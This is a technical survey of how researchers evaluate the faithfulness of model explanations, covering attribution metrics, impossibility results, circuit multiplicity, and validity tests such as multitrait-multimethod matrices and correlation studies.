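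Yeh and colleagues prove that several popular explanation methods are each optimal for some choice of perturbations. For tiny changes to single features, the optimal method is the gradient. For removing one feature at a time, it is occlusion, which records how much the score falls when each feature is hidden. For a particular weighting of feature subsets, it is Shapley values, which average what each feature adds to the score over every order in which the features could be added. A researcher's choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which method scores best.

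### Eight metrics in one form

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega show that all three metrics can disagree about a single output. Their example is a model with four features and three rival attributions. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two features with the highest attributions serve as the rationale. (The model's scores here run up to 20, but dividing everything by 20 would turn them into probabilities without changing any ranking.)

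| Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each metric has a different winner. Nor is the model a strange one, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

To find out where such disagreements come from, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite existing metrics in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

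faithfulness of e = A over comparisons ω drawn from ν of [ℓ(ω)]

Here e is the explanation, and a researcher has to choose the other three parts. The distribution ν determines which changed inputs to try. The assessment rule ℓ determines how much the model's response to each one supports the explanation. The aggregation rule A, usually an average, combines the assessments into one number. Comprehensiveness uses only one changed input, the original without the rationale, and the assessment is how far the model's score falls.

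They rebuild eight metrics this way, and each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

| Metric | Changed input | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infidelity | Random perturbation | Attributions predict the change in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random set of features replaced | Sets with larger total attributions cause larger falls | Correlation |
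| Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | Score falls | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked image regions scrambled, step by step | Score falls early | Average |
| Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to top-ranked features | Score changes in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion curve | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image | Score rises early | Average |
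| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to all other features | Score stays the same | Average |

The first two metrics test whether attribution sizes match changes in the score. The next three test whether disturbing the marked features matters, and the last three test whether the marked features are enough or whether the others can safely change.

### Why the metrics disagree

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of disagreement:

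- Rival concepts. One researcher might call an explanation faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it, while another might be satisfied if removing the marked features lowers the score.
- Different specifications. Researchers might share a concept that leaves some details open, and fill in those details differently.
- Different indicators. Two metrics might aim at exactly the same quantity and differ only in their measurement errors.

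They think different specifications are the best explanation. All eight metrics are based on the model's scores on original and changed inputs, so the concept seems to be shared. Because the functional reproduces each metric exactly, they argue that the metrics define different quantities rather than estimate a common one more or less well. They also argue, without relying on the functional, that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy and only a definite claim can be accurate, but a list of words or numbers doesn't state one. Someone who offers "superb" as a rationale might mean that the word was enough for the prediction, or that the prediction would have changed without it.

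This last argument is convincing. In the model that needs only one of the two words, each word is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary, so no improvement in measurement would make sufficiency and comprehensiveness agree.

The arguments from the functional are weaker because they partly assume the shared standard. A metric qualifies only if it judges explanations by the model's scores on particular inputs. As the paper acknowledges, this excludes metrics that retrain the model or alter its internal parts, which is where we would expect rival concepts of faithfulness to appear. A researcher who studies circuits might well say that an explanation can predict every output and still be unfaithful, because the model reaches those outputs in some other way.

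Exact reproduction doesn't rule out measurement error either. The total score on an anxiety questionnaire can have an exact formula and still be a poor indicator of anxiety. Similarly, deleting words can leave text unlike anything the model saw in training. The model's score might then fall because the text is odd, even if the deleted words had little to do with the original prediction. Shanklin and colleagues allow that some choices, such as what replaces the missing features, could count as either specification or measurement.

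The functional also can't screen out metrics that measure plausibility. One such metric multiplies the share of a heat map's heat that falls on the chest by the model's score for the original X-ray. This product meets all the formal conditions for a faithfulness metric. But the model's score is the same for every map of a given output, so the product ranks those maps only by the share of their heat on the chest. The conditions only constrain how to rewrite a metric, and the paper does insist that anyone who uses one must still justify it. Even so, fitting a metric into the functional is no evidence of discriminant validity.

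### How a setting can narrow the choice

Shanklin and colleagues use credit denials to show what such a justification might look like. US lenders who deny credit must state the principal reasons, and these must describe factors that the lender actually scored. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed comparing the denied applicant with an approved reference applicant and using Shapley values to divide the difference in their risk scores among the factors. The lender would then report the factors with the largest shares.

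There are two reasons to prefer a reference near the passing score over a very strong applicant. In a notice, the lender explains why it denied the application instead of approving it, and one of the regulator's example methods uses the averages of applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

It helps less with joint effects. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. If the figure for credit use were an error, correcting it would lower the score by 4, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

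Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If someone had both a short history and heavy credit use, and either was enough to trigger the penalty, changing just one would leave the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter. The film-review example has the same problem. The purpose of the notices rules out some specifications but leaves more than one.

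### What a low correlation can mean

This complicates the test for convergent validity. As with the AI benchmarks, a low correlation between two metrics may mean that one is invalid or that they measure different things. The correlation also depends on which models and explanations are tested.

Suppose every test model relies on a single word, and the rationales sometimes mark that word and sometimes an irrelevant one. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness will then correlate perfectly, since the right word gets the best score on both and the wrong word gets the worst. Now suppose that half the models need only one of two words, either of which will do, the other half need both, and every rationale marks just one of them. The same two metrics will then have a correlation of −1, once we reverse the sufficiency scores so that high is good on both.

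Researchers can avoid this problem by testing metrics in cases where the different readings of an explanation should be either all true or all false, such as models that rely on a single word. If the metrics disagree in these cases, that is evidence against at least one of them. In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, it may be best to treat sufficiency and comprehensiveness as separate traits and to measure each in several ways, such as by deleting words and by replacing them with neutral ones.

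### What attributions cannot reveal

An explanation may lack the information needed to answer even a precise question. In both film-review models, "superb" and "moving" have Shapley values of 0.5 each. Someone who saw only those numbers couldn't tell whether deleting "superb" would change the prediction.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over some baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP (which uses Shapley values) and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

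Suppose a user looks at an attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near this input, for example that raising a feature raises the output or that it lowers it. Specificity is the lowest probability of deciding correctly when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the same when the second is true. For any complete and linear method, and any way of reading its attributions,

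specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1. The theorem assumes that the model could be any function from a fairly rich set, which is normally true of neural networks, and that the baseline includes inputs some distance away.

A model with one feature shows why this happens. Suppose the feature is income, and the model outputs 0 at the baseline income of 0 and 1 at an applicant's income of 1. Completeness requires the attribution to be 1, whatever the model does in between. One model's output might rise steadily from 0 to 1, while another's might rise to 1.5 halfway and then fall to 1. A little more income would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second.

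This is a worst-case result, so trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on local changes sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, all the methods were close to guessing, but each feature was a single pixel, and people don't usually read heat maps one pixel at a time.

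The Shapley value in the income example is still correct, because income does account for the whole difference between the applicant and the baseline. The mistake is to use it to predict the effect of a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. For instance, they calculate that roughly 20,000 queries would be enough to check whether a model is sensitive to ten watermark pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, as long as the output can't change too abruptly.

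*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each feature separately can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for methods that score whole groups.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Looking inside the model does not necessarily settle the matter, even when the network is small enough to search exhaustively. In one experiment in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit on its own. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly, and each of the 85 had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates.

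They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that behaved like its steps. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tried two candidate algorithms and tested each match by changing internal values and checking whether the network responded as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

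The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem, because two circuits that differ by one connection count as two. But the competing algorithms do conflict, and choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one. Language models are also very different from these toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales would need to show why.

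*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two published studies that proposed mutually inconsistent mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model. The paper suggests comparing rival explanations on qualities such as simplicity and how well they predict data that the researchers hadn't used. But new data can help only if the explanations predict different results for an experiment that researchers can run.

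### Unstated assumptions

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the circuit that produces it in the model. To infer that it is, researchers need extra assumptions, which Lin and Liu (2026) call identification assumptions in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*.

In activation patching, a researcher replaces some of the model's internal activations and watches the output. If the output changes as expected, the researcher can conclude that those activations normally carry the relevant information only by assuming, among other things, that the replacement did not switch on a parallel pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The researcher can't check that assumption from the size of the change, since such a pathway could produce the same change.

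Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Eight relied fully or partly on a validation score, such as the size of a patching effect, where they should have stated their assumptions. The other two were written mainly to criticize existing methods.

A second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but this adds very little because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, which would rarely reveal whether a paper had a section on assumptions. The coders also often disagreed about what counted as substituting a score for an assumption, so the count ranges from 19 to 26 depending on how the researchers resolved the disagreements. The smaller audit is more informative because it searched the main text, though it had only one coder and the researchers chose the ten papers themselves.

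Lin and Liu want authors to state whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Doing this for a faithfulness metric would also help readers judge whether to worry when it disagrees with another metric.

### Testable without being unique

One pragmatic reply to the results on circuits is that if an explanation lets people predict and control a model, it may not matter that other explanations would do so equally well. This is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but it leaves unanswered how the model reached its output.

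A better reply is that many claims about mechanisms don't require a unique explanation. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out which claims a finite experiment can establish. Imagine all the mechanisms that would make a claim false, and find the one that is hardest to tell apart from the real mechanism. Let D\* be the average information per trial that the best available experiment gives for distinguishing the two. If D\* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, a test that is sure to confirm the claim in the end, and whose chance of confirming a false one is at most α, needs on average at least

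log(1/α) / D\*

trials. With α = 0.05 and D\* = 0.03 (using natural logarithms), that is about 100.

The value of D\* depends on what the experimenter can access. He and colleagues built two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that respond identically to every input at a certain delay. Experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay have a D\* of zero, so they cannot tell the networks apart. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

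The wording of the claim also matters. "Some word is enough for a positive prediction" is true of the film-review model that needs only one of two words. Either word can prove it, so nobody has to decide which one is the real reason. In tests on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues checked claims of this form. A typical claim was that at most two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) were enough to carry the answer to a task. To check a set of heads, they replaced its outputs with those from a different prompt and saw whether the model switched to that prompt's answer. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each.

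Claims that rule out alternatives take more interventions to establish. To show that no pair of heads was enough, the researchers had to test every pair, which took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. Together, the two kinds of claim determined the exact size of the smallest circuit in six of 16 combinations of model and task. An exhaustive check can sometimes also show that a circuit is unique. In each of five small models that differed only in their random starting point, it found exactly one pair of heads that was enough. So whether a circuit is unique seems to depend partly on how large its components are and how small it has to be.

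These tests confirm only the claim as worded, for prompts like those sampled. They don't show what the heads compute, or that a label such as "capital-city heads" is right.

They are stricter, however, than the common practice of estimating a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and accepting the claim if the estimate clears the threshold. When the best circuit's true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The stricter test accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 attempts.

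## Correlation studies of faithfulness metrics

Researchers can test whether two faithfulness metrics measure the same thing by scoring many explanations with both and correlating the scores. A low correlation may only mean that the metrics define faithfulness differently. It may also mean that one of them is noisy, so we need to know how reliable each metric is before drawing strong conclusions.

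### Treating images as raters

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, made an early attempt to do this with tests from psychology. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and ships. It classified 86% of the test images correctly. They then used four saliency methods to draw maps for all 10,000 test images:

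- Sensitivity scores each pixel by the size of the gradient there.
- Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value.
- Deep Taylor decomposition passes the output score back through the network layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.
- SHAP approximates each pixel's Shapley value.

They also ran an edge detector, which marks outlines in a photograph without using the network. Its maps often look like real saliency maps, so it is a good test of whether a metric gives a poor score to an explanation that has nothing to do with the model.

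Two of the metrics work by deleting pixels step by step:

1. Rank the pixels by how relevant the map says they are.
2. Replace the top pixel with the average colour of the dataset, or with a random colour, and record the network's confidence in its original answer.
3. Do the same with the next pixel, and so on, up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels.
4. Average the falls in confidence.

In symbols, with f(x) for the confidence on the original image, x_k for the image after k replacements and L for the number of steps:

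score = [1 / (L + 1)] × sum over k from 1 to L of [f(x) − f(x_k)]

Researchers can also start from the bottom of the ranking. Here is an invented example with three steps:

| Pixels replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence, most relevant first | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Confidence, least relevant first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

When the most relevant pixels come first, a high score is good because it means the pixels that the map marks matter. A low score is good when the least relevant pixels come first, since the lowest-ranked pixels should not matter.

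The remaining metric changes one pixel at a time, restoring each before changing the next. Its score is the correlation, across pixels, between a pixel's relevance on the map and the fall in the model's confidence when that pixel is changed. To save computing time, Tomsett and colleagues used the same 100 randomly chosen pixels in every image.

They then treated each image as a rater who ranks the saliency methods, much as several psychologists might each score the same set of tests. If a metric is consistent, most images should produce a similar ranking. The usual statistic for this is Krippendorff's alpha:

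α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values under 0.65 unreliable. These are the results, with 100 steps for the deletion scores:

| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Average colour, without | Random colour, with edge detector | Random colour, without |
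| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The highest value in the study was 0.48, which means that the rankings for different images disagreed about half as much as random rankings would. Part of this agreement came from ranking the edge detector low, and without the edge detector the value was 0.37.

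However, a low alpha doesn't prove that a metric has a lot of random error. SHAP might really describe the network better on frogs, and gradient × input might do so on ships, in which case even a perfect metric would rank the methods differently from image to image. The result does show that a method's average score is little help in deciding which method to trust for the next image. The averages were very precise because there were 10,000 images, so the low alpha matters less to someone who only wants to know which method scored best overall.

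The average scores were also inconsistent. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient × input scored best if the replacement was the average colour, and SHAP scored best if it was a random colour. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the edge detector scored best and gradient × input scored worst.

The edge detector ranked first even though it ignores the model, which is a clear failure of discriminant validity. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. First, an edge detector gives low relevance to large patches of even colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes very little information. Second, gradient × input and SHAP give some pixels negative relevance, so deleting the "least relevant first" removes the most negative pixels before the neutral ones. On the 1,600 images where the network was less confident, the methods with negative values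 did better than random deletion.

### When a positive correlation means disagreement

Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the metrics with each other across images, separately for each saliency method. They call this a kind of reliability, but Campbell and Fiske would call it convergent validity if the metrics were different enough.

The signs need care because a low score is good when the least relevant pixels go first. With those scores reversed, so that a positive number always means agreement, the correlations are:

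| Pair of metrics | Sensitivity | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pixel at a time, most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| One pixel at a time, least relevant first | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Most relevant first, least relevant first | −0.28 | −0.53 | −0.77 | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| Most relevant first with average colour, same with random colour | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

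The one-pixel metric correlates weakly, at best, with both deletion scores. The two deletion scores are negatively correlated with each other. On images where SHAP did well under one deletion order, it tended to do badly under the other.

One likely reason is that some images are fragile. If the network's confidence collapses whichever pixels we replace, the fall is large in both orders, which counts for the map when the most relevant pixels go first and against it when they go last. Consistent with this, the study found that when the most relevant pixels went first, the scores of the four saliency methods rose and fell together across images, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67. Tomsett and colleagues count this in the metric's favour, but a faithful map and an unfaithful one should score differently, and a score that depends mostly on the image is a poor measure of the map. Comparing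 each map with random deletion on the same image would probably remove some of this effect.

The highest agreement was between two versions of the same metric that differed only in the replacement colour. Campbell and Fiske would expect such similar procedures to agree most, but the agreement was still as low as 0.57.

These results all come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them only as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable. A different kind of metric later gave better results. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, made mosaics of four photographs, two of which showed the target class, such as tabby cats, and measured how much of a map's positive relevance fell on those two. For a 50-layer network, alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from 1,000 classes. For an 11-layer network,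 it stayed below 0.6.

A metric's consistency depends on the model and can be fairly high. But a map that marks a single pixel on one of the cats would get a perfect score, as Fresz and colleagues more or less point out. The metric also assumes that the network finds its evidence for "cat" in the pictures of cats. That is reasonable for a good classifier, but the metric can't show whether the network used the cat or the sofa behind it.

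### How the replacement changes the result

Newer networks allow other ways to delete part of an image, and the choice still matters a lot. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested saliency methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or no lesion. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention.

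They deleted patches in order of relevance, starting with the highest, and measured the area under the confidence curve. A lower area is better because it means that confidence fell sooner. They tried four kinds of deletion: painting the patch black, painting it white, filling it with the darkest value in that scan, and blocking it from the attention mechanism so that the network never receives it. Here are the results for random order and for four of the methods, two of which (Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM) combine gradients with the network's attention:

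| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value | Blocked attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods score about the same as random order. The best method scores 0.346 and random order scores 0.355, with overlapping 95% intervals. The patches were darker than anything in the real scans, so the network was probably reacting to the unfamiliar input. Its confidence fell so quickly that a good map had little chance to do better than a random one. With blocked attention, the gap between Grad-CAM and random order is 0.176, and their intervals are far apart.

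In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the kind of deletion greatly affects whether the test can distinguish good methods from random ones. They conclude that the ranking of methods also depends strongly on the kind of deletion, but although Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places at the top, they never differ by more than 0.01 and their intervals always overlap. In correlation studies, a metric that gives nearly everything the same score is unlikely to correlate strongly with anything, so someone who compared the black-patch test with another metric might find almost no agreement and blame the other metric.

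HiResCAM does worse than Grad-CAM in all four columns. Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is faithful in some networks where Grad-CAM isn't, but their proof is about a kind of convolutional network, and the model here is a transformer. The result suggests that a guarantee for one architecture may not help with another.

The comparison also depends on whether a map is specific to one class. Grad-CAM explains the score for a particular class, while some attention-based methods only show where information flowed, whatever the class. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes. With blocked attention, its score went from 0.336 to 0.475, which is close to random and worse than the 0.407 and 0.413 of the two attention-based methods. A good part of Grad-CAM's lead apparently came from using class-specific maps.

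The differences in score were hard to see in the maps. In a malignant example, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, and a radiologist would probably have approved of all of their maps.

There were only 116 test scans, and the classifier was right 57% of the time. A map can still be right or wrong about how a weak classifier makes its predictions, but we don't know whether a more accurate classifier would give the same results.

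### A multitrait-multimethod matrix for explanations

None of these studies measured a second construct alongside faithfulness, so they couldn't test discriminant validity in the way Campbell and Fiske recommend. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) measured both faithfulness and readability (how easily people can understand an explanation) and built a multitrait-multimethod matrix for them.

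The explanations were "concepts" inside Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers and 70 million parameters. A concept here is anything in the model that is more active on some words than on others. The study used 100 neurons and 100 SAE features from the middle of the model. One SAE feature, for instance, was active on words like "north", "west" and "southern".

To measure a concept's faithfulness, they disturbed it and recorded what happened to the model's next-word predictions. They disturbed it in two ways. One was a tiny push in the direction that makes the concept more active. The other was ablation, which removes the concept altogether. Suppose h is the list of numbers inside the model at some word, and v is the concept's direction, so that its activity is v·h. The smallest change that brings the activity to zero is:

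h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 1), the activity is 7. Ablation subtracts 3.5 from both numbers, which leaves (−0.5, 0.5) and an activity of 0.

They measured the effect on the output in four ways: the change in the model's error, in the whole distribution of predictions, in the score of the word the model had predicted, and in the score of the correct word. Pairing these measures with the two disturbances gave eight combinations, but they skipped one because it was too slow to compute.

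To measure readability, they collected the words that most activate a concept (the input side) and the words that the concept makes the model more likely to produce (the output side). Then they calculated how similar the words in each list are to each other. Some measures used how often the words occur together, and others used how close their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model) are. They also included an existing procedure in which GPT-4 writes a description of the concept and then uses the description to predict the concept's activity.

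Before testing validity, Li and colleagues checked reliability. They computed each measure twice, compared its results across batches of text, and required at least 0.9 on both checks. Four measures failed. GPT-4's score changed too much when recomputed, and one faithfulness measure and both readability measures based on word co-occurrence varied too much between batches. That left six measures of faithfulness and four of readability.

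Three people also rated the 200 concepts for readability, and their ratings agreed quite well. The best automatic measure for the input side had a rank correlation of 0.70 with these ratings, and the best one for the output side had a rank correlation of 0.80.

The correlations between the measures came out roughly like this:

| | Faithfulness | Input readability | Output readability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
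| Faithfulness | about 0.5 | | |
| Input readability | 0.0 to 0.3 | moderate | |
| Output readability | 0.0 to 0.3 | below 0.15 | moderate |

Faithfulness measures agree with each other more than they agree with readability, which at first sight is what we would hope for. These are Kendall correlations, which tend to be lower than ordinary ones, so the agreement is a little better than 0.5 suggests. In the same study, for example, GPT-4's score had a Kendall correlation of 0.54 with people's ratings of input readability and an ordinary correlation of 0.70. The results were similar in other layers and in GPT-2, another small language model.

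The average correlation of about 0.5 among the faithfulness measures is limited evidence of convergence, because it mixes pairs of nearly identical procedures with pairs that differ more, and only the pairs that differ are good evidence. Measures agreed more when they disturbed the concept or measured the effect in the same way, as we would expect from method variance. Even the pairs that differ have a lot in common. All six measures disturb the model's activations along the same direction and use the next word to measure the effect, so a slight error in the concept's direction will make all of them wrong.

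The low correlations with readability are also weak evidence, because Li and colleagues measured faithfulness by disturbing the model and readability by comparing words. Campbell and Fiske's third rule requires at least one procedure that measures both traits. The study had none, so we can't tell whether the faithfulness measures would have passed.

Conclusions about validity also depend on how the traits are defined. Input and output readability correlate below 0.15, which is less than some of the correlations between readability and faithfulness. This low correlation is a failure of convergent validity if readability is one trait, but evidence of discriminant validity if it is two, as Li and colleagues treat it. They may well be right, since a concept can respond to one kind of word and promote another. But it is best to decide whether readability is one trait or two before looking at the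 correlations.

Mixing neurons with SAE features probably raised the correlations. The SAE features did better on average than the neurons on every measure compared. When one group does better on everything, pooling the two makes the measures look more related than they are within either group. Separate correlation matrices for neurons and SAE features would have shown how much of the 0.5 was due to pooling.

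Finally, an explanation can be readable and still contradict expert beliefs. A feature in a medical model that is active on the names of X-ray machines would be very readable, since anyone could see what the words have in common. But a radiologist would object if the model used it to diagnose pneumonia. A metric can therefore be unrelated to readability and still reward explanations for matching what experts expect.

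### Training on one metric and testing on the others

Correlating scores on a fixed set of explanations doesn't show how deliberately improving one metric affects another. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models' chains of thought in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. In their framework, FaithMATE, a model writes several chains of thought for each question, and the researchers score them with one metric. They then train the model either on the highest-scoring chain alone or to prefer that chain to the lowest-scoring one, and measure the trained model with all the metrics.

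Four of the metrics tamper with the chain of thought and look at the probability of the original answer:

- Early Answering cuts the reasoning short.
- Adding Mistake inserts an error and lets the model continue from there.
- Filler Token replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols.
- Paraphrasing rewords the first part and lets the model write the rest again.

For Early Answering, Adding Mistake and Filler Token, a large drop in the answer's probability is good because it suggests that the answer depended on the reasoning. For Paraphrasing, the probability should stay the same because the meaning hasn't changed. The two deletion orders for saliency maps similarly have opposite ideal results.

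Sun and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about science and one about logic. Training on one of these four metrics improved another in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and in 51 of 72 on the logic questions. If improvement were as likely as not, we'd expect 36. So there is some carry-over between metrics, but not a lot, and the average gains were small, between about 0.01 and 0.02 for the more successful training targets on a scale from −1 to 1.

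The clearest conflict was between Adding Mistake and Paraphrasing. Training on Adding Mistake made the Paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model trained to react to changes in its reasoning may also react to harmless ones. When they merged a model trained on Early Answering with one trained on Filler Token, the Early Answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38, Filler Token from 0.15 to 0.38, and Adding Mistake from 0.10 to 0.23. But Paraphrasing moved further from its ideal value of 0, from −0.022 to −0.040.

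They also used a metric that intervenes on the model's knowledge instead of its text. It makes the model unlearn the information in one reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes. The score is the proportion of steps for which the answer changes. Training on the text-based metrics improved this score in 40 of 48 cases. Conversely, training on the unlearning score improved the text-based metrics in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions.

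This is better evidence of convergence than the agreement among the text-based metrics, because the procedures have less in common. But the size of the effect varied widely. On the science questions, training on Filler Token improved the unlearning score about 83% as much as direct training did, while training on Adding Mistake improved it about a fifth as much.

An improvement shared by several metrics is not necessarily an improvement in faithfulness. On the science questions, every trained model also became more accurate, by 6 to 8 percentage points on average. A model that starts out more confident in its answer can lose more confidence when someone removes its reasoning, so greater confidence alone could raise several scores at once. Sun and colleagues read the chains of thought and found that most of the shared improvement came from reasoning that fitted the answer better. In one example,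 a model that had argued against the option it chose argued for that option after training. This is better for the reader, but a model could learn to write a consistent argument without changing how it picks the answer. Sun and colleagues say that they measured how far the metrics agree and did not verify that any of them is valid.

### Overlap between circuits

Circuits need a different kind of comparison, because a circuit is a set of components and not a score. If two methods look for the circuit behind the same behaviour, we can ask how many components they both find. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either:

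J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common.

Mechanistic Validity, a website from 2026 that names no authors, proposes using this measure of overlap to build Campbell and Fiske's matrix for circuits. The traits would be circuits for different tasks, and the methods would be different ways of finding them. Two methods count as independent only if they don't share a major assumption. Two gradient-based methods wouldn't qualify, but a method that disturbs activations and one that only inspects the model's weights might. The website's rule of thumb is that an overlap above 0.6 between independent methods is strong evidence, and one below 0.3 is a warning that the circuit depends on the method.

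The site illustrates this with a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and researchers traced this ability to 26 attention heads. In an invented example, a weight-based method finds 24 heads, 20 of which are among the 26. The two sets then share 20 of 30 distinct heads, an overlap of 0.67. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the same circuit contains a matrix, but its only value is an estimate of about 0.61, and the other entries are question marks. The case study notes that nobody has reported a systematic comparison.

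Fixed thresholds are risky because the overlap expected by chance depends on circuit size. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads. Two random sets of 26 and 24 heads would share about 4, for an overlap of just under 0.1, so 0.67 would be well above chance. But two random sets of 100 heads would share about 69, for an overlap of 0.53, so methods that select most of the model will seem to agree even if they choose heads at random.

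For discriminant validity, Mechanistic Validity proposes a selectivity ratio. F is how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on a task:

S = [F(task it was found on) − F(related task)] / F(task it was found on)

If a circuit scored 0.80 on the names task and 0.20 on subject-verb agreement (again, invented numbers), S would be 0.75. S would be 0 if the circuit did equally well on both tasks, and negative if it did better on the related task. S is only informative when the two tasks are fairly similar, since we would not expect a circuit for names to do arithmetic.

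A low ratio may mean that the method picks out the same busy components whatever the task, or that the model really uses the same components for both tasks. The full matrix can help distinguish these explanations, because a method's bias should raise the overlap between different circuits only when the same method found them both. Mechanistic Validity also requires this same-method overlap to be higher than the overlap between different circuits found by different methods. This requirement seems mistaken, because Campbell and Fiske had no such rule and two methods without any bias would fail it.

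Published figures exist for a few parts of such a matrix. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes how circuits for one task in one model changed as researchers varied reasonable choices, such as how to disable components and which prompts to use. Instability, which falls as Jaccard overlap rises, was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so the circuits overlapped more than chance would predict. However, their agreement in what they did was almost exactly at chance level (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement).

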